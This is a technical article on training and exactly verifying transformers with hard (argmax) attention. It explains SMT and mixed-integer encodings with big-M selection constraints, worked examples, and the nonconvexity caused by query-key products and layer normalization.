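# Training and exactly verifying transformers with hard (argmax) attention

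## What hard attention is and what it means to verify a network exactly

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Attention is the step that moves information between positions in the sequence. In standard attention, each position receives a weighted average of information from all positions. In hard attention, each position instead copies information from the single position that scores highest.

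Replacing the weighted average with a hard choice makes it easier to prove things about a trained network. A choice among finitely many positions can be expressed in logic and linear arithmetic, which automatic solvers handle well, but the weighted average uses exponentials, which they do not handle exactly. The drawback is that a hard choice has no useful gradient for ordinary training to follow.

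### From softmax to argmax

The basic unit is the attention head, which holds three learned matrices. Multiplying the vector at position i by these matrices gives a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for query i is the dot product of the query and the key, usually divided by the square root of their length d:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

A weighting function then turns each query's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. A layer runs several heads in parallel, then applies a small feed-forward network at each position. This network commonly uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

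The usual weighting function is softmax, which gives position j the weight e^(sⱼ) divided by the sum of e^(sₖ) over all positions k. For example, if a query has the scores (3, 7, 4, 7) over four positions, an example from Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), softmax gives weights of roughly (0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484). A softmax weight is never exactly 0 unless a mask hides the position, and never exactly 1 unless only one position is available, as Yang, Strobl and colleagues point out in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*.

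Hard attention, or argmax attention, puts all the weight on one position with the highest score. Here positions 2 and 4 tie, so the definition needs a tie-breaking rule. Leftmost-hard attention takes position 2 and rightmost-hard attention takes position 4; another possible rule takes the tied position nearest to the query. Average-hard attention does not choose at all and splits the weight equally among the tied positions. If the four values are the numbers 1, 5, 2 and 9, the head's output depends heavily on the rule:

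| Weighting function | Weights for scores (3, 7, 4, 7) | Output for values (1, 5, 2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.009, 0.484, 0.024, 0.484) | 6.83 |
| Leftmost-hard | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Rightmost-hard | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 9 |
| Average-hard | (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) | 7 |

The three hard rules agree when there is no tie. The score gap, the difference between a query's highest and second-highest scores, measures how far the query is from a tie. It is 0 for the scores (3, 7, 4, 7) and 1 for (3, 7, 4, 6).

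The tie-breaking rule changes what a network can compute. *Unique Hard Attention* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2025) compares finite-precision transformers with linear temporal logic, a language for stating what holds before or after a given point in a string. Transformers that can use both leftmost and rightmost attention have the same expressive power as the full logic. Those with only leftmost attention match a strictly weaker fragment, as do transformers with soft attention.

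Softmax attention can be given a temperature, a positive number τ that divides every score before softmax is applied. As τ goes to 0, the weights approach those of average-hard attention, as *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes. In the example, the two losing positions together hold about 3.3% of the weight at τ = 1 and about 0.14% at τ = 0.5. When positions tie for the highest score, the weights do not approach those of leftmost or rightmost hard attention, because softmax always gives equal scores equal weights.

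### What an exact verifier decides

A verification question consists of an input region and a property. The region might be every image within a small distance of a given photograph, or every string of up to eight symbols. Bollig gives several examples of properties. Robustness requires that small changes to an input don't change the predicted class. A fairness property requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features get the same decision. Equivalence requires that two networks give the same class for every input in the region, which would justify replacing a large network with a small one.

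An exact verifier searches for a violation by combining a mathematical description of the network with the negation of the property and checking whether any input in the region satisfies both. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, describes the two outcomes in solver terms. "Unsatisfiable" means that the property holds for every input in the region, even if there are infinitely many. "Satisfiable" comes with a specific input on which the network violates the property. Testing a sample of inputs can also find a violation, but it can't prove that none exists unless the sample includes every input in the region.

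To get such answers the network has to be in a form that a solver accepts. For ReLU networks the translation is short. A unit y = ReLU(z) becomes the statement "either z ≤ 0 and y = 0, or z > 0 and y = z", and everything else in the network is a linear equation. Two families of software work on statements of this kind:

- An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) decides whether a formula that mixes true-or-false conditions with arithmetic can hold. It searches over the conditions and hands the linear inequalities that result to an arithmetic procedure. Z3 is a widely used one.
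- Mixed-integer linear programming, or MILP, minimizes or maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable restricted to 0 or 1 can record whether a ReLU is on. For a robustness question the solver minimizes the margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival; if the minimum is positive, no input in the region makes the rival win.

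Both work by branching. An MILP solver first lets the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values, which leaves an ordinary linear program that it can solve quickly. The solution gives a bound on the true optimum. If the bound rules out a violation, the solver drops that case. Otherwise, it fixes one variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, then repeats the process in each branch.

The choices, rather than the linear arithmetic, determine how long this takes. Without ReLUs, and with the region and property both given as lists of linear inequalities, linear programming settles the question in polynomial time. Bollig shows that with ReLUs, deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. "Exact" therefore means that any answer the solver returns is correct, though it may run out of time before returning one.

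### What softmax takes away

Softmax does not fit this scheme, because it contains exponentials and a division. With only two positions, the softmax weight of the first is the sigmoid of the score difference, and sigmoids already make exact verification difficult. Bollig presents a result that verifying networks that combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and one logarithmic activation is equivalent to deciding arbitrary logical statements about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Whether any algorithm can do that is Tarski's exponential function problem, which Bollig lists as open. An algorithm does exist for ReLU networks, though it can be slow.

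If the inputs are short strings over a small alphabet, a verifier can still check a network exactly by running it on all of them, whatever activations it uses. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, checked small counting networks this way on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. However, the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, and a region of images with continuously varying pixels contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier can't run them all.

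Most work on softmax transformers gives up exactness instead. Bound-propagation methods, such as the well-known CROWN family, push linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer until they reach the margin. A positive lower bound on the margin proves that the property holds, but a negative one is inconclusive, because a violating input may exist or the bounds may just be loose. Somani's check of a small transformer with a piecewise-linear normalization step could also be inconclusive. It assumed that a perturbed input stays on the same linear piece, and it returned "unknown" for 64 of the 128 inputs of each task, although Somani found no actual violation.

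*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) isolates how much of the looseness comes from softmax itself. The verifier is given only an interval for each score and a fixed coefficient for each position, and must compute the smallest softmax-weighted average of the coefficients. The paper proves that the minimum lies at a corner of the box of intervals, where every score is at one end of its interval, because the average moves in only one direction as a single score rises and the others stay fixed. It also proves that, once the coefficients are sorted, the verifier needs to check only K + 1 corners for K positions, rather than all 2^K.

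In the running example, suppose each score in (3, 7, 4, 7) can vary by up to 1, while the values 1, 5, 2 and 9 stay fixed as coefficients. The worst corner raises the scores of the three smaller values and lowers the score of the 9, which reduces the output from 6.83 to about 5.26.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi then added this exact step to a CROWN-style verifier and compared it with the standard version on the same trained networks. One network used 16 image patches to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With pixel changes of up to 0.03, the standard verifier certified 20.3% of the correctly classified images and the new one certified 77.8%. With changes of up to 0.05, the figures were 0.2% and 26.0%. Since the networks were the same, most of the standard verifier's failures at 0.03 were due to the verifier rather than the networks. On the harder task of telling all ten digits apart, the rate at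 0.02 rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

Bounds can remain loose even when the softmax step is exact. Independent intervals ignore that scores vary together, and that scores and values depend on the same input. Treating each query separately can also combine worst cases that no single input produces. A verifier can remove some of this looseness by splitting the input region into branches, but this takes a lot of computation for softmax. On one four-token attention block, a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per instance certified 50.0% of inputs, while the method of Rezazadeh and Davoodi certified 62.5% in well under a second. Rezazadeh and Davoodi write that complete methods for softmax attention work on small instances but do not scale to dense attention.

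### What argmax offers instead

In the earlier box, each of the scores (3, 7, 4, 7) varies by up to 1. With softmax, the output can take a continuum of values. Hard attention with a tie-breaking rule always selects position 2 or 4, because their scores stay at or above 6 while the other two stay at or below 5. The output is therefore 5 or 9, so the verifier has two cases to examine.

Linear inequalities describe each case. Under the leftmost rule, the query selects position 2 exactly when s₂ > s₁, s₂ ≥ s₃ and s₂ ≥ s₄, and the output is then v₂, with no attention weights. (A later section covers the trouble that the strict inequality causes for solvers.) If we fix the selected position for every query in every head, and fix each ReLU as on or off, every remaining step is a linear map. The whole network is then one linear function on the part of the input region where those choices hold. A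 solver can check each such part with linear programming, and together the parts cover the region.

This needs the scores to be linear in the input, but in a standard head each score is the product of a query and a key, which both depend on the input. Layer normalization is another obstacle, since it divides by a standard deviation computed from the data. Removing it seems to do little harm to performance. Somani took all 25 normalization steps out of a model the size of GPT-2 after training, and its loss on web text rose by only 0.0087.

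A single head over 16 positions has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ cases, because each of its 16 queries can select any of the 16 positions. Each ReLU can double that number. A solver is practical only if it can discard most cases in bulk, as the intervals discarded positions 1 and 3 above.

Sparsemax, which Somani's model uses, is another piecewise-linear replacement for softmax. Like argmax, it gives many positions a weight of exactly zero. But its nonzero weights are fractions that change with the scores, so multiplying them by the values still produces a product of two unknowns, whereas hard attention only copies a value.

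### Soft model, hard model and program

Since argmax gives no useful gradient, researchers usually train a hard-attention network in a softer form first, and a project can produce three versions of the network. The soft model is the network during training, with smooth substitutes for its discrete choices. The hard model replaces every substitute with an argmax. In some designs, notably the Transformer Programs that Lee and colleagues studied, a further step converts the discrete computation into Python code, called the extracted program. The three versions can give different outputs even though they share their learned parameters.

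The difference can be large. Lee and colleagues trained such a network to add numbers of one or two digits and stopped at an intermediate checkpoint. The soft model got 90.50% of the answers completely right, while the program extracted from the same checkpoint got 14.16%. The two were scored slightly differently, but that doesn't explain the drop, because the program's scoring ignored filler symbols that the soft model had to get right.

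Soft and hard attention nearly agree when the gap between the highest score and the rest is large relative to the softmax temperature. If one position's score exceeds all others by at least γ, softmax at temperature τ gives each other position a weight of at most e^(−γ/τ). With four positions and a gap of 1, the other three together hold at most 0.00014 of the weight at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 1 the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. When the top scores tie exactly, lowering the temperature does not make softmax match leftmost-hard attention. In the running example, the cooled soft head outputs 7 while the leftmost-hard head outputs 5. Yang and colleagues proved a general version for average-hard attention, in which a soft transformer with the same parameters approximates the hard one if its temperature is low enough relative to the gap. A proof about the hard model carries over to the soft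 one only if somebody also checks this condition and shows that the remaining error cannot change the answer.

A solver's formula may also differ from the code that runs. Somani's proofs apply to a circuit in exact real or rational arithmetic, not to the network's floating-point execution, and separate tests compare the two. Lee and colleagues accept a counterexample from Z3 only after running the extracted program on it and seeing the wrong answer. When the solver finds no violation, they have no equally quick test of the proof and still have to establish that the formula represents the program faithfully.

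A program can also have no corresponding trained network. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs in C-RASP, a small counting language that researchers use to describe what transformers can compute. They learn these programs directly from examples because the existing translations into C-RASP start from idealized transformers rather than trained ones. A theorem about such a program may be correct and useful, but it doesn't show what a transformer trained on the same examples would do.

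## Encoding the argmax choice with binary selection variables

For one query, a few linear inequalities define when a given position wins. A network contains many queries, with too many combinations of winners to list, so the verifier needs one set of constraints that covers every combination and leaves the choice to the solver. MILP encodes this choice with binary selection variables, where zⱼ equals 1 if the query attends to position j and 0 otherwise.

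Nobody seems to have published an MILP experiment on argmax attention, so the encoding below combines standard parts from ReLU network verification. It assumes each score is a linear function of the input, possibly plus a constant. Scores in a standard head are not linear, a problem discussed in the next section.

### One query and n keys

Suppose the query has scores s₁, …, sₙ, and the verifier knows bounds lⱼ ≤ sⱼ ≤ uⱼ that hold for every input in the region. Interval arithmetic supplies such bounds cheaply, by setting each input variable to whichever end of its range makes the score largest or smallest. The choice then takes two kinds of constraint:

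- z₁ + … + zₙ = 1, with every zⱼ equal to 0 or 1
- sⱼ + Mⱼₖ(1 − zⱼ) ≥ sₖ for every pair of different keys j and k, where Mⱼₖ = uₖ − lⱼ

The equation makes the query select exactly one key. If it selects key j, then zⱼ = 1, the term with Mⱼₖ vanishes, and the inequality becomes sⱼ ≥ sₖ for every other key k, so key j must have the highest score. If zⱼ = 0, the inequality becomes sⱼ + uₖ − lⱼ ≥ sₖ, which always holds because sⱼ ≥ lⱼ and sₖ ≤ uₖ. An inequality that a constant switches off in this way is called a big-M constraint. When keys tie for the highest score, the solver may pick any of them, so the constraints match Bollig's definition of argmax as the set of all highest-scoring positions, with no tie-breaking rule.

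Any constant larger than uₖ − lⱼ would also be correct, but it would slow the solver down. The solver starts from the relaxation, in which zⱼ may be a fraction. At zⱼ = 0.9, key j may still fall short of key k by up to 0.1 × Mⱼₖ, which is 0.1 if the constant is 1 and 100 if it is 1,000. With a constant of 1,000, the constraint excludes almost nothing. For ReLU units, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) compares an encoding that uses the lower and upper bounds separately with an otherwise identical one that uses the larger of the two on both sides. The second is slightly looser.

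The pairwise constraints number n(n − 1), which is 240 for 16 keys. A shorter version follows the encoding of a maximum by Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*. It adds one variable y for the highest score and requires, for every key j,

- y ≥ sⱼ
- y ≤ sⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)(U₋ⱼ − lⱼ), where U₋ⱼ is the largest upper bound among the other keys

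This takes 2n constraints, or 32 for 16 keys. The relaxation is looser because each key uses the same constant for all competing keys, including those with low upper bounds.

### Copying the selected value

If the values are constants, the head's output is the sum v₁z₁ + … + vₙzₙ. Exactly one z equals 1, so the sum equals the selected value. Values can be constant in the first layer, for example, where an attacker who can change only the last token of a sequence leaves the values of all the other tokens fixed.

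In later layers the values usually vary with the input, and multiplying vⱼ by zⱼ would give a product of two variables. Big-M constraints avoid it. Let each value lie between Lⱼ and Uⱼ, and let L and U be the smallest and largest of these bounds over all keys. The output o then satisfies, for every key j,

vⱼ − (Uⱼ − L)(1 − zⱼ) ≤ o ≤ vⱼ + (U − Lⱼ)(1 − zⱼ)

When zⱼ = 1, the two bounds on o coincide and force o = vⱼ, while zⱼ = 0 lets o take any value between L and U. Since a value is a vector, each coordinate needs its own 2n constraints, but all coordinates share the same selection variables.

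These constraints can be loose when z is fractional. Take two keys whose values range from 0 to 2, and suppose that both values are in fact 0. At z = (0.5, 0.5) the constraints still permit an output of 1, although no mixture of 0 and 0 gives 1. A tighter version adds a variable wⱼ for each product zⱼvⱼ and sets o = w₁ + … + wₙ, with

- Lⱼzⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ Uⱼzⱼ
- vⱼ − Uⱼ(1 − zⱼ) ≤ wⱼ ≤ vⱼ − Lⱼ(1 − zⱼ)

When zⱼ is binary, these constraints force wⱼ to be either vⱼ or 0. In the case just given, they force both products, and therefore the output, to be 0. This formulation doubles the number of constraints and adds n variables per coordinate.

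### The same choice for an SMT solver

An SMT formula can state the selection directly, with no bounds and no large constants. Somani lists comparisons, maxima, selection of a fixed number of top entries and finite disjunctions among the operations that linear arithmetic with branches expresses readily. Argmax attention is the case with one top entry. For three keys and the leftmost rule, the output is

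if s₁ ≥ s₂ and s₁ ≥ s₃ then v₁, else if s₂ ≥ s₃ then v₂, else v₃

For longer sequences, tracking the best key so far keeps the formula short. The formula starts with the score and value of key 1. At each later key, an if-then-else replaces both the score and the value if the new score is strictly higher. This takes 15 comparisons for 16 keys and works whether or not the values are constant. The strict comparison implements the leftmost rule, because a later key with an equal score does not replace the earlier one.

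An SMT solver relies on contradictions because it has no relaxation to give it a numerical bound. When it finds that some comparisons can't all hold together, it adds a clause that rules out that combination for the rest of the search.

### A worked example

Let the input be a single number x between 0 and 1, and let one query have three keys with scores x, 1 − x and 0.4 and corresponding values 2, −1 and 5. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 2.

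The property holds because the larger of the first two scores, x and 1 − x, is always at least 0.5. Key 3, which scores 0.4, is therefore never selected, and the output is −1 or 2. Interval bounds cannot prove this because they treat the first two scores as independent. Each score ranges from 0 to 1, so the bounds allow both to be 0 at once, in which case key 3 would be selected.

With the bounds [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0.4, 0.4], the six big-M constraints simplify as follows:

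| Selected key | Rival | M | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | z₁ ≤ 2x |
| 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4z₁ ≤ x |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | z₂ ≤ 2 − 2x |
| 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4z₂ ≤ 1 − x |
| 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6z₃ ≤ 1 − x |
| 3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6z₃ ≤ x |

The solver maximizes the output, 2z₁ − z₂ + 5z₃, and first lets the selection variables be fractions. Adding the last two constraints gives 1.2z₃ ≤ 1, so z₃ can be at most 5/6, which it reaches at x = 0.5. The remaining 1/6 goes to z₁, because key 1 has a higher value than key 2. The relaxation therefore has a maximum of 2 × 1/6 + 5 × 5/6 = 4.5. No input actually produces this output, but the bound is above 2, so the solver can't yet conclude anything.

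The solver then branches on z₃. Setting z₃ = 1 requires x ≥ 0.6 and x ≤ 0.4, which is impossible, so the solver discards that branch. Setting z₃ = 0 leaves 2z₁ − z₂, which is at most 2. The solver has closed both branches after three linear programs, so the property holds for every x in the interval, including x = 0.5, where keys 1 and 2 tie.

The SMT solver reaches the same result by contradiction. An output above 2 must come from key 3, so both earlier conditions in the if-then-else must fail. The second fails only if 1 − x < 0.4, which means x > 0.6. The first fails only if x < 0.5 or x < 0.4. Both contradict x > 0.6, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

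### How large the encoding becomes

A transformer with 2 layers of 4 heads that reads 16 tokens makes 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 choices, one per query in each head. Each choice needs 16 selection variables, one per key, for a total of 2,048. The pairwise comparisons add 30,720 constraints, or 4,096 in the shorter version. If a value has 8 coordinates and all values vary, the basic value-copying constraints add another 32,768. The ReLU units need additional binary variables.

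Since the variables in each group sum to 1, the 2,048 variables allow 16¹²⁸ combinations, about 10¹⁵⁴, rather than 2²⁰⁴⁸. If a causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a head needs 136 variables instead of 256, and the network needs 1,088. If the property also concerns only the output at the last token, the second layer needs only that token's queries, which leaves 608 variables in 68 groups.

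The nearest published experiment uses sparsemax attention, whose weights are piecewise linear but can be fractions. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, verified a small transformer that warns drivers when their car is about to leave its lane. The transformer had one layer with two heads and read ten time steps of driving data. The solver searched for the smallest change to the last time step that would alter the predicted direction. Because sparsemax depends on the order of the scores, the encoding sorts them with a matrix of binary variables, then uses big-M constraints to find which positions get nonzero weight. The full problem had about 2,500 binary variables, 4,000 linear constraints and 700 quadratic constraints.

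Liao and colleagues propose two ways to speed up the solver. The first computes tighter bounds on the attention weights by combining the lowest possible score of one position with the highest possible scores of the others, and vice versa. The second searches a small region around the original input first and expands it step by step, so that each search works with narrow ranges. Without any tightening, the solver explored 9.3 million branches and took 2,367 seconds on average over five inputs, with some runs stopped after about an hour. The best combination of the two methods cut these averages to 0.5 million branches and 223 seconds.

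On this network, argmax would need 200 binary variables, compared with 2,200 for the sparsemax encoding. For each of the 20 queries, sparsemax uses a 10 × 10 sorting matrix and 10 further variables, while argmax would use one selection variable for each of the ten scores. The solving time might not fall in proportion, since it depends on how many choices remain open and how tight the relaxation is.

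Lee and colleagues timed the SMT solver Z3 on a four-layer hard-attention program with 16 heads per layer, though its heads select by matching discrete symbols instead of comparing real-valued scores. The query for inputs of length seven, including a start symbol, took 5,923 seconds. At length eight, Z3 had not finished after eight hours, and Lee and colleagues instead ran the program on all 279,936 inputs, which can be faster than using a solver when the set of inputs is small and finite.

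### Excluding keys and tightening bounds

The easiest way to shrink the problem is to remove keys that can't win. If one key's score is always at least 3, the encoder can fix the selection variable at 0 for any key whose score never exceeds 2.5. For maxima, Tjeng and colleagues drop any candidate whose upper bound is at most the largest lower bound. For attention, the upper bound must be strictly smaller, because dropping a candidate that can at best tie doesn't change the maximum but may change which value the head copies.

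In the lane-departure setting, exclusion alone would remove most of the selection variables. Only the last of the ten time steps varies, so each of the first nine queries has nine constant scores, and only the key with the highest of these or the last key can win. These queries would need two variables each and the last query would need ten, for a total of 9 × 2 + 10 = 28 per head. The two heads would therefore need 56 variables instead of 200, assuming that no constants tie for the highest score.

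Interval bounds lose information when scores vary together. If the scores are x and x − 0.1 for x between 0 and 1, the intervals are [0, 1] and [−0.1, 0.9], which rule out neither key. Bounding the difference between the scores rules out the second key, because its score is always 0.1 lower. Pairwise differences still can't rule out key 3 in the three-key example, because key 3 can beat key 1 at some inputs and key 2 at others, but never both at once.

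A linear program can test a key against all its rivals at once. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (Anderson, Huchette and colleagues, 2018) gives such a test for a maximum of linear functions. It finds the input where the candidate's lead over its closest rival is largest. For key 3, the lead is the smaller of 0.4 − x and 0.4 − (1 − x), which is largest at x = 0.5, where it equals −0.1. Because this is negative, key 3 never wins, and the encoder can remove it before the search starts. The relaxation then proves the property without branching. The network with 16 tokens would need up to 2,048 of these linear programs, one per selection variable.

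Tjeng and colleagues reduce the time spent on such tests by computing interval bounds first and using linear programs only where a better bound could still improve the encoding. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, this reduced the average time per image from 7.77 to 3.52 seconds. Computing the bounds over only the small region around the image had a larger effect. When they were computed over all possible images instead, the average time rose to 57.96 seconds and the average number of branches rose from 1.91 to about 650.

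Their verifier handled networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs because it could determine from the bounds that a large fraction of the units were always on or always off. The corresponding quantity for attention is the number of keys per query that remain after exclusion, which depends on the score gaps in the trained network and on the size of the region. Excluding keys in one layer also narrows the range of scores in the next, because it narrows that layer's inputs. In the example, removing key 3 narrows the output range from [−1, 5] to [−1, 2]. The exclusion test remains valid in the next layer even if it uses a relaxation of the earlier layers, because the relaxation includes every output those layers can produce.

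The encoding needs no selection variables when the tokens alone determine the selection. Somani replaces learned attention heads with fixed rules based on token identities and positions, and checks one prompt at a time, so every selection is a constant.

### Branching on whole groups

If 16 keys remain, branching on a single variable divides the work unevenly. Setting zⱼ = 1 determines which key the query selects, but setting zⱼ = 0 still leaves 15 candidates. When the relaxation spreads its weight over many keys, the zⱼ = 0 branch barely changes the bound, because the removed key's weight moves to another key.

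The solver can instead split the group, requiring the winner to be among the first eight keys in one branch and among the last eight in the other. Four such splits isolate one key out of 16. MILP solvers support this when the user declares the group a special ordered set, meaning that at most one of its variables can be nonzero. A split need not follow token order, and it makes sense to separate keys whose values affect the property differently. In the example, the useful split separates key 3 from the other two, which is the same as branching on z₃.

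Each decision also restricts the input. In the example, choosing key 1 implies x ≥ 0.5, which the solver can use to tighten bounds in other heads and later layers. Branching early on first-layer queries therefore tends to help more than the same number of branches near the output, although resolving every first-layer choice may be wasteful if few of them affect the property.

### Stronger formulations of the maximum

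The remaining weakness is that the big-M relaxation can be loose. Anderson and colleagues show how loose it can be even for a single ReLU. Suppose the unit adds 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half are 1 and half are −1. The sum and the true output are both 0, but the relaxation allows an output of 50. Every input is at an end of its range, so the tightest convex relaxation would give exactly 0. The big-M constraints are looser because they depend only on the sum, not on the individual inputs.

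Anderson and colleagues distinguish between sharp and ideal formulations. A formulation is sharp if its relaxation gives the tightest convex region for the input and the maximum. A sharp formulation is ideal if the selection variables are also 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation. The difference matters for attention because a head copies the value at the highest-scoring position, not the maximum score itself.

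One ideal formulation gives every key its own scaled copy of the input. The copies must add up to x, and the copy for key j must lie in zⱼ times the part of the input region where key j has the highest score. In the example, the copy x₃ for key 3 must satisfy x₃ ≤ 0.4z₃ and x₃ ≥ 0.6z₃, which is possible only if z₃ = 0. The relaxation then has a maximum of 2, and the solver proves the property with one linear program.

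The copies add many continuous variables. If each of the 16 tokens is a vector of 32 numbers, a layer's input has 512 coordinates, so giving each of the 2,048 selection variables a copy of that input would add about a million variables.

The sharp formulation avoids the copies by adding inequalities that tie the maximum more closely to the input. There can be exponentially many, but Anderson and colleagues have an efficient method for finding the most violated one, so the solver can add them as needed. In the example, the inequalities don't help. The point x = 0.5, z₁ = 1/6, z₃ = 5/6 satisfies all of them with a maximum score of 0.5, the correct maximum at that input. The selection variables still give the wrong winner, and the relaxation still allows an output of 4.5.

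The published timings concern ReLU networks, where the maximum has only two candidates, 0 and the unit's input. Anderson and colleagues prove that in this case the sharp formulation is also ideal. They tested four approaches on 100 robustness questions for each of two digit classifiers, with a limit of 1,800 seconds per question. By default the solver generates some extra inequalities of its own, and one of the approaches was big-M with that feature turned off. The second classifier was trained with a penalty that pushes weights toward zero. The average times, computed as shifted geometric means, were:

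| Formulation | Standard training | Training with the weight penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, solver's own inequalities off | 1,800 s (every run timed out) | 1,731 s |
| Big-M | 1,233 s | 994 s |
| Ideal, with copies of the input | 890 s | 1,253 s |
| Big-M plus the added inequalities | 174 s | 13.7 s |

The two ideal relaxations are equally tight for each unit, but their running times differ by a factor of 5 on one network and about 90 on the other. The formulation with copies was even slower than plain big-M on the second network. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of branches, but larger linear programs make each branch slower.

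In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Kronqvist and colleagues (2021) divide a unit's inputs into groups and add one variable per group. This allows a compromise between the big-M relaxation, which uses a single group, and the tightest relaxation, which uses one group per input. With a few groups, they solved 25% more problems within an hour than with big-M, and the solved problems took less than half the time on average.

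For attention, it would make sense to exclude keys first and then choose a formulation for each query. If two keys remain, the query's choice is a maximum of two linear functions, like a ReLU, so the inequalities that worked well for ReLUs apply directly. If three remain, an ideal relaxation needs three copies of the input instead of 16. If most keys remain, the copies probably require too much computation, and big-M with group branching is the practical choice.

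## Attention scores as products of two unknowns

The encoding in the previous section assumed that every attention score is a linear function of the input. In a standard head, each score is a sum of products of query and key coordinates, which both depend on the input. Replacing softmax with argmax does not change how these scores are computed.

*Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that feed-forward networks never multiply two perturbed quantities, while attention does so twice, when it multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. Hard attention keeps the first product but removes the second, because big-M constraints are enough to copy a value.

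### An example with two inputs

Let the input be two numbers x and y, each between −1 and 1. The query is (x, 1), key 1 is (y, 0) and key 2 is (0, 0.25), so the scores are xy and 0.25. The head selects key 1 when xy > 0.25. This holds at (1, 1) and at (−1, −1), but not halfway between them at (0, 0), where the first score is 0. The inputs for which the head selects key 1 form two separate regions near opposite corners of the input square.

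The region where key 2 wins is not convex either. Key 2 wins at (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), where the first score is 0.2, but it loses at their midpoint (0.6, 0.6), where the first score is 0.36. A list of linear inequalities that must all hold describes a convex region, so no such list can describe either region.

Once the selected key is fixed, the remaining constraints are therefore quadratic and nonconvex, so the problem is no longer a linear program. Finding a point that satisfies such constraints is NP-hard in general, even with no binary choices left.

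Argmax still helps because the constraints now contain only polynomials, so the open problem about exponentials no longer applies. Alfred Tarski published an algorithm in 1948 that decides any statement about polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, although general algorithms of this kind are very slow.

Argmax also keeps the degree of the scores from growing with depth. An argmax head only copies a value, so where the argmax choices and ReLU states are fixed, a network without layer normalization is linear in the input, and every score in every layer is at most quadratic. Sparsemax multiplies the values by weights that depend on the input, so the output can have degree 3 after one layer and degree 9 after two.

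### How a solver bounds a product

A solver that accepts quadratic constraints typically replaces each product p = xy with planes. If x lies between lₓ and uₓ, and y between l_y and u_y, the product satisfies

- p ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓl_y and p ≥ u_y x + uₓ y − uₓu_y
- p ≤ u_y x + lₓ y − lₓu_y and p ≤ l_y x + uₓ y − uₓl_y

In the example, these planes allow any p from −1 to 1 at the point (0, 0), where the true product is 0. The error at the center of a box is always the product of its two half-widths. Splitting the range of x in half reduces the error to 0.5, and splitting both ranges reduces it to 0.25.

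*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with ReLU, which becomes exactly linear on both sides of a single split at zero. A product of two unknowns never becomes exactly linear, so the solver keeps splitting until the error falls below a numerical tolerance. Getting the error below one millionth across the whole square would take about a million boxes for this one product, though the solver can skip boxes where one key clearly wins. A proof remains valid because the true value of the product always lies between the planes, but cases that fall within the tolerance may stay undecided.

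The network from the previous section, with 2 layers of 4 heads and 16 tokens, computes 2,048 scores. If queries and keys have 8 coordinates, these scores require 16,384 products.

### What argmax cancels

Argmax depends only on the order of a query's scores, so adding the same amount to all of them, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the choice. Softmax is also unaffected by a shift, but rescaling changes its weights. With argmax, the encoder can therefore drop the temperature and the 1/√d factor, which Bollig lists as optional. It can also drop any constant vector added to the keys, because such a vector shifts all of a query's scores equally.

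For example, dividing the scores (3, 7, 4, 6) by 8 gives (0.375, 0.875, 0.5, 0.75), and position 2 still has the highest score. But the gap between the top two scores shrinks from 1 to 0.125, so a gap is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores. The factor does still matter while the soft model is training.

Multiplying a query by a positive factor does not change which key it selects, even if the factor differs between queries or depends on the input. Only the query's direction therefore matters, not its length. If queries and keys are single numbers, the direction is a sign, and a positive query selects the largest key while a negative one selects the smallest. One binary variable for the sign can then replace all of that query's products, but the head cannot select any key between these extremes. With two or more coordinates, the direction varies continuously, and the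 comparison q · (kⱼ − kₖ) ≥ 0 still multiplies two unknowns.

### Layer normalization

Layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of a token's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale and shift. The division makes it nonlinear. Each normalized coordinate nᵢ satisfies σnᵢ = xᵢ − μ, where σ² is the average of the squares (xᵢ − μ)². The first equation multiplies two unknowns, σ and nᵢ, and the second is quadratic, so both are nonconvex constraints of the same kind as those for the attention scores.

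The scale invariance removes part of this difficulty. If the query is a linear function of a normalized token, with no added constants, dividing by σ changes only the query's length, so the encoder can skip the division. It must still divide for the values, and for the keys, since each key comes from a different token with its own σ.

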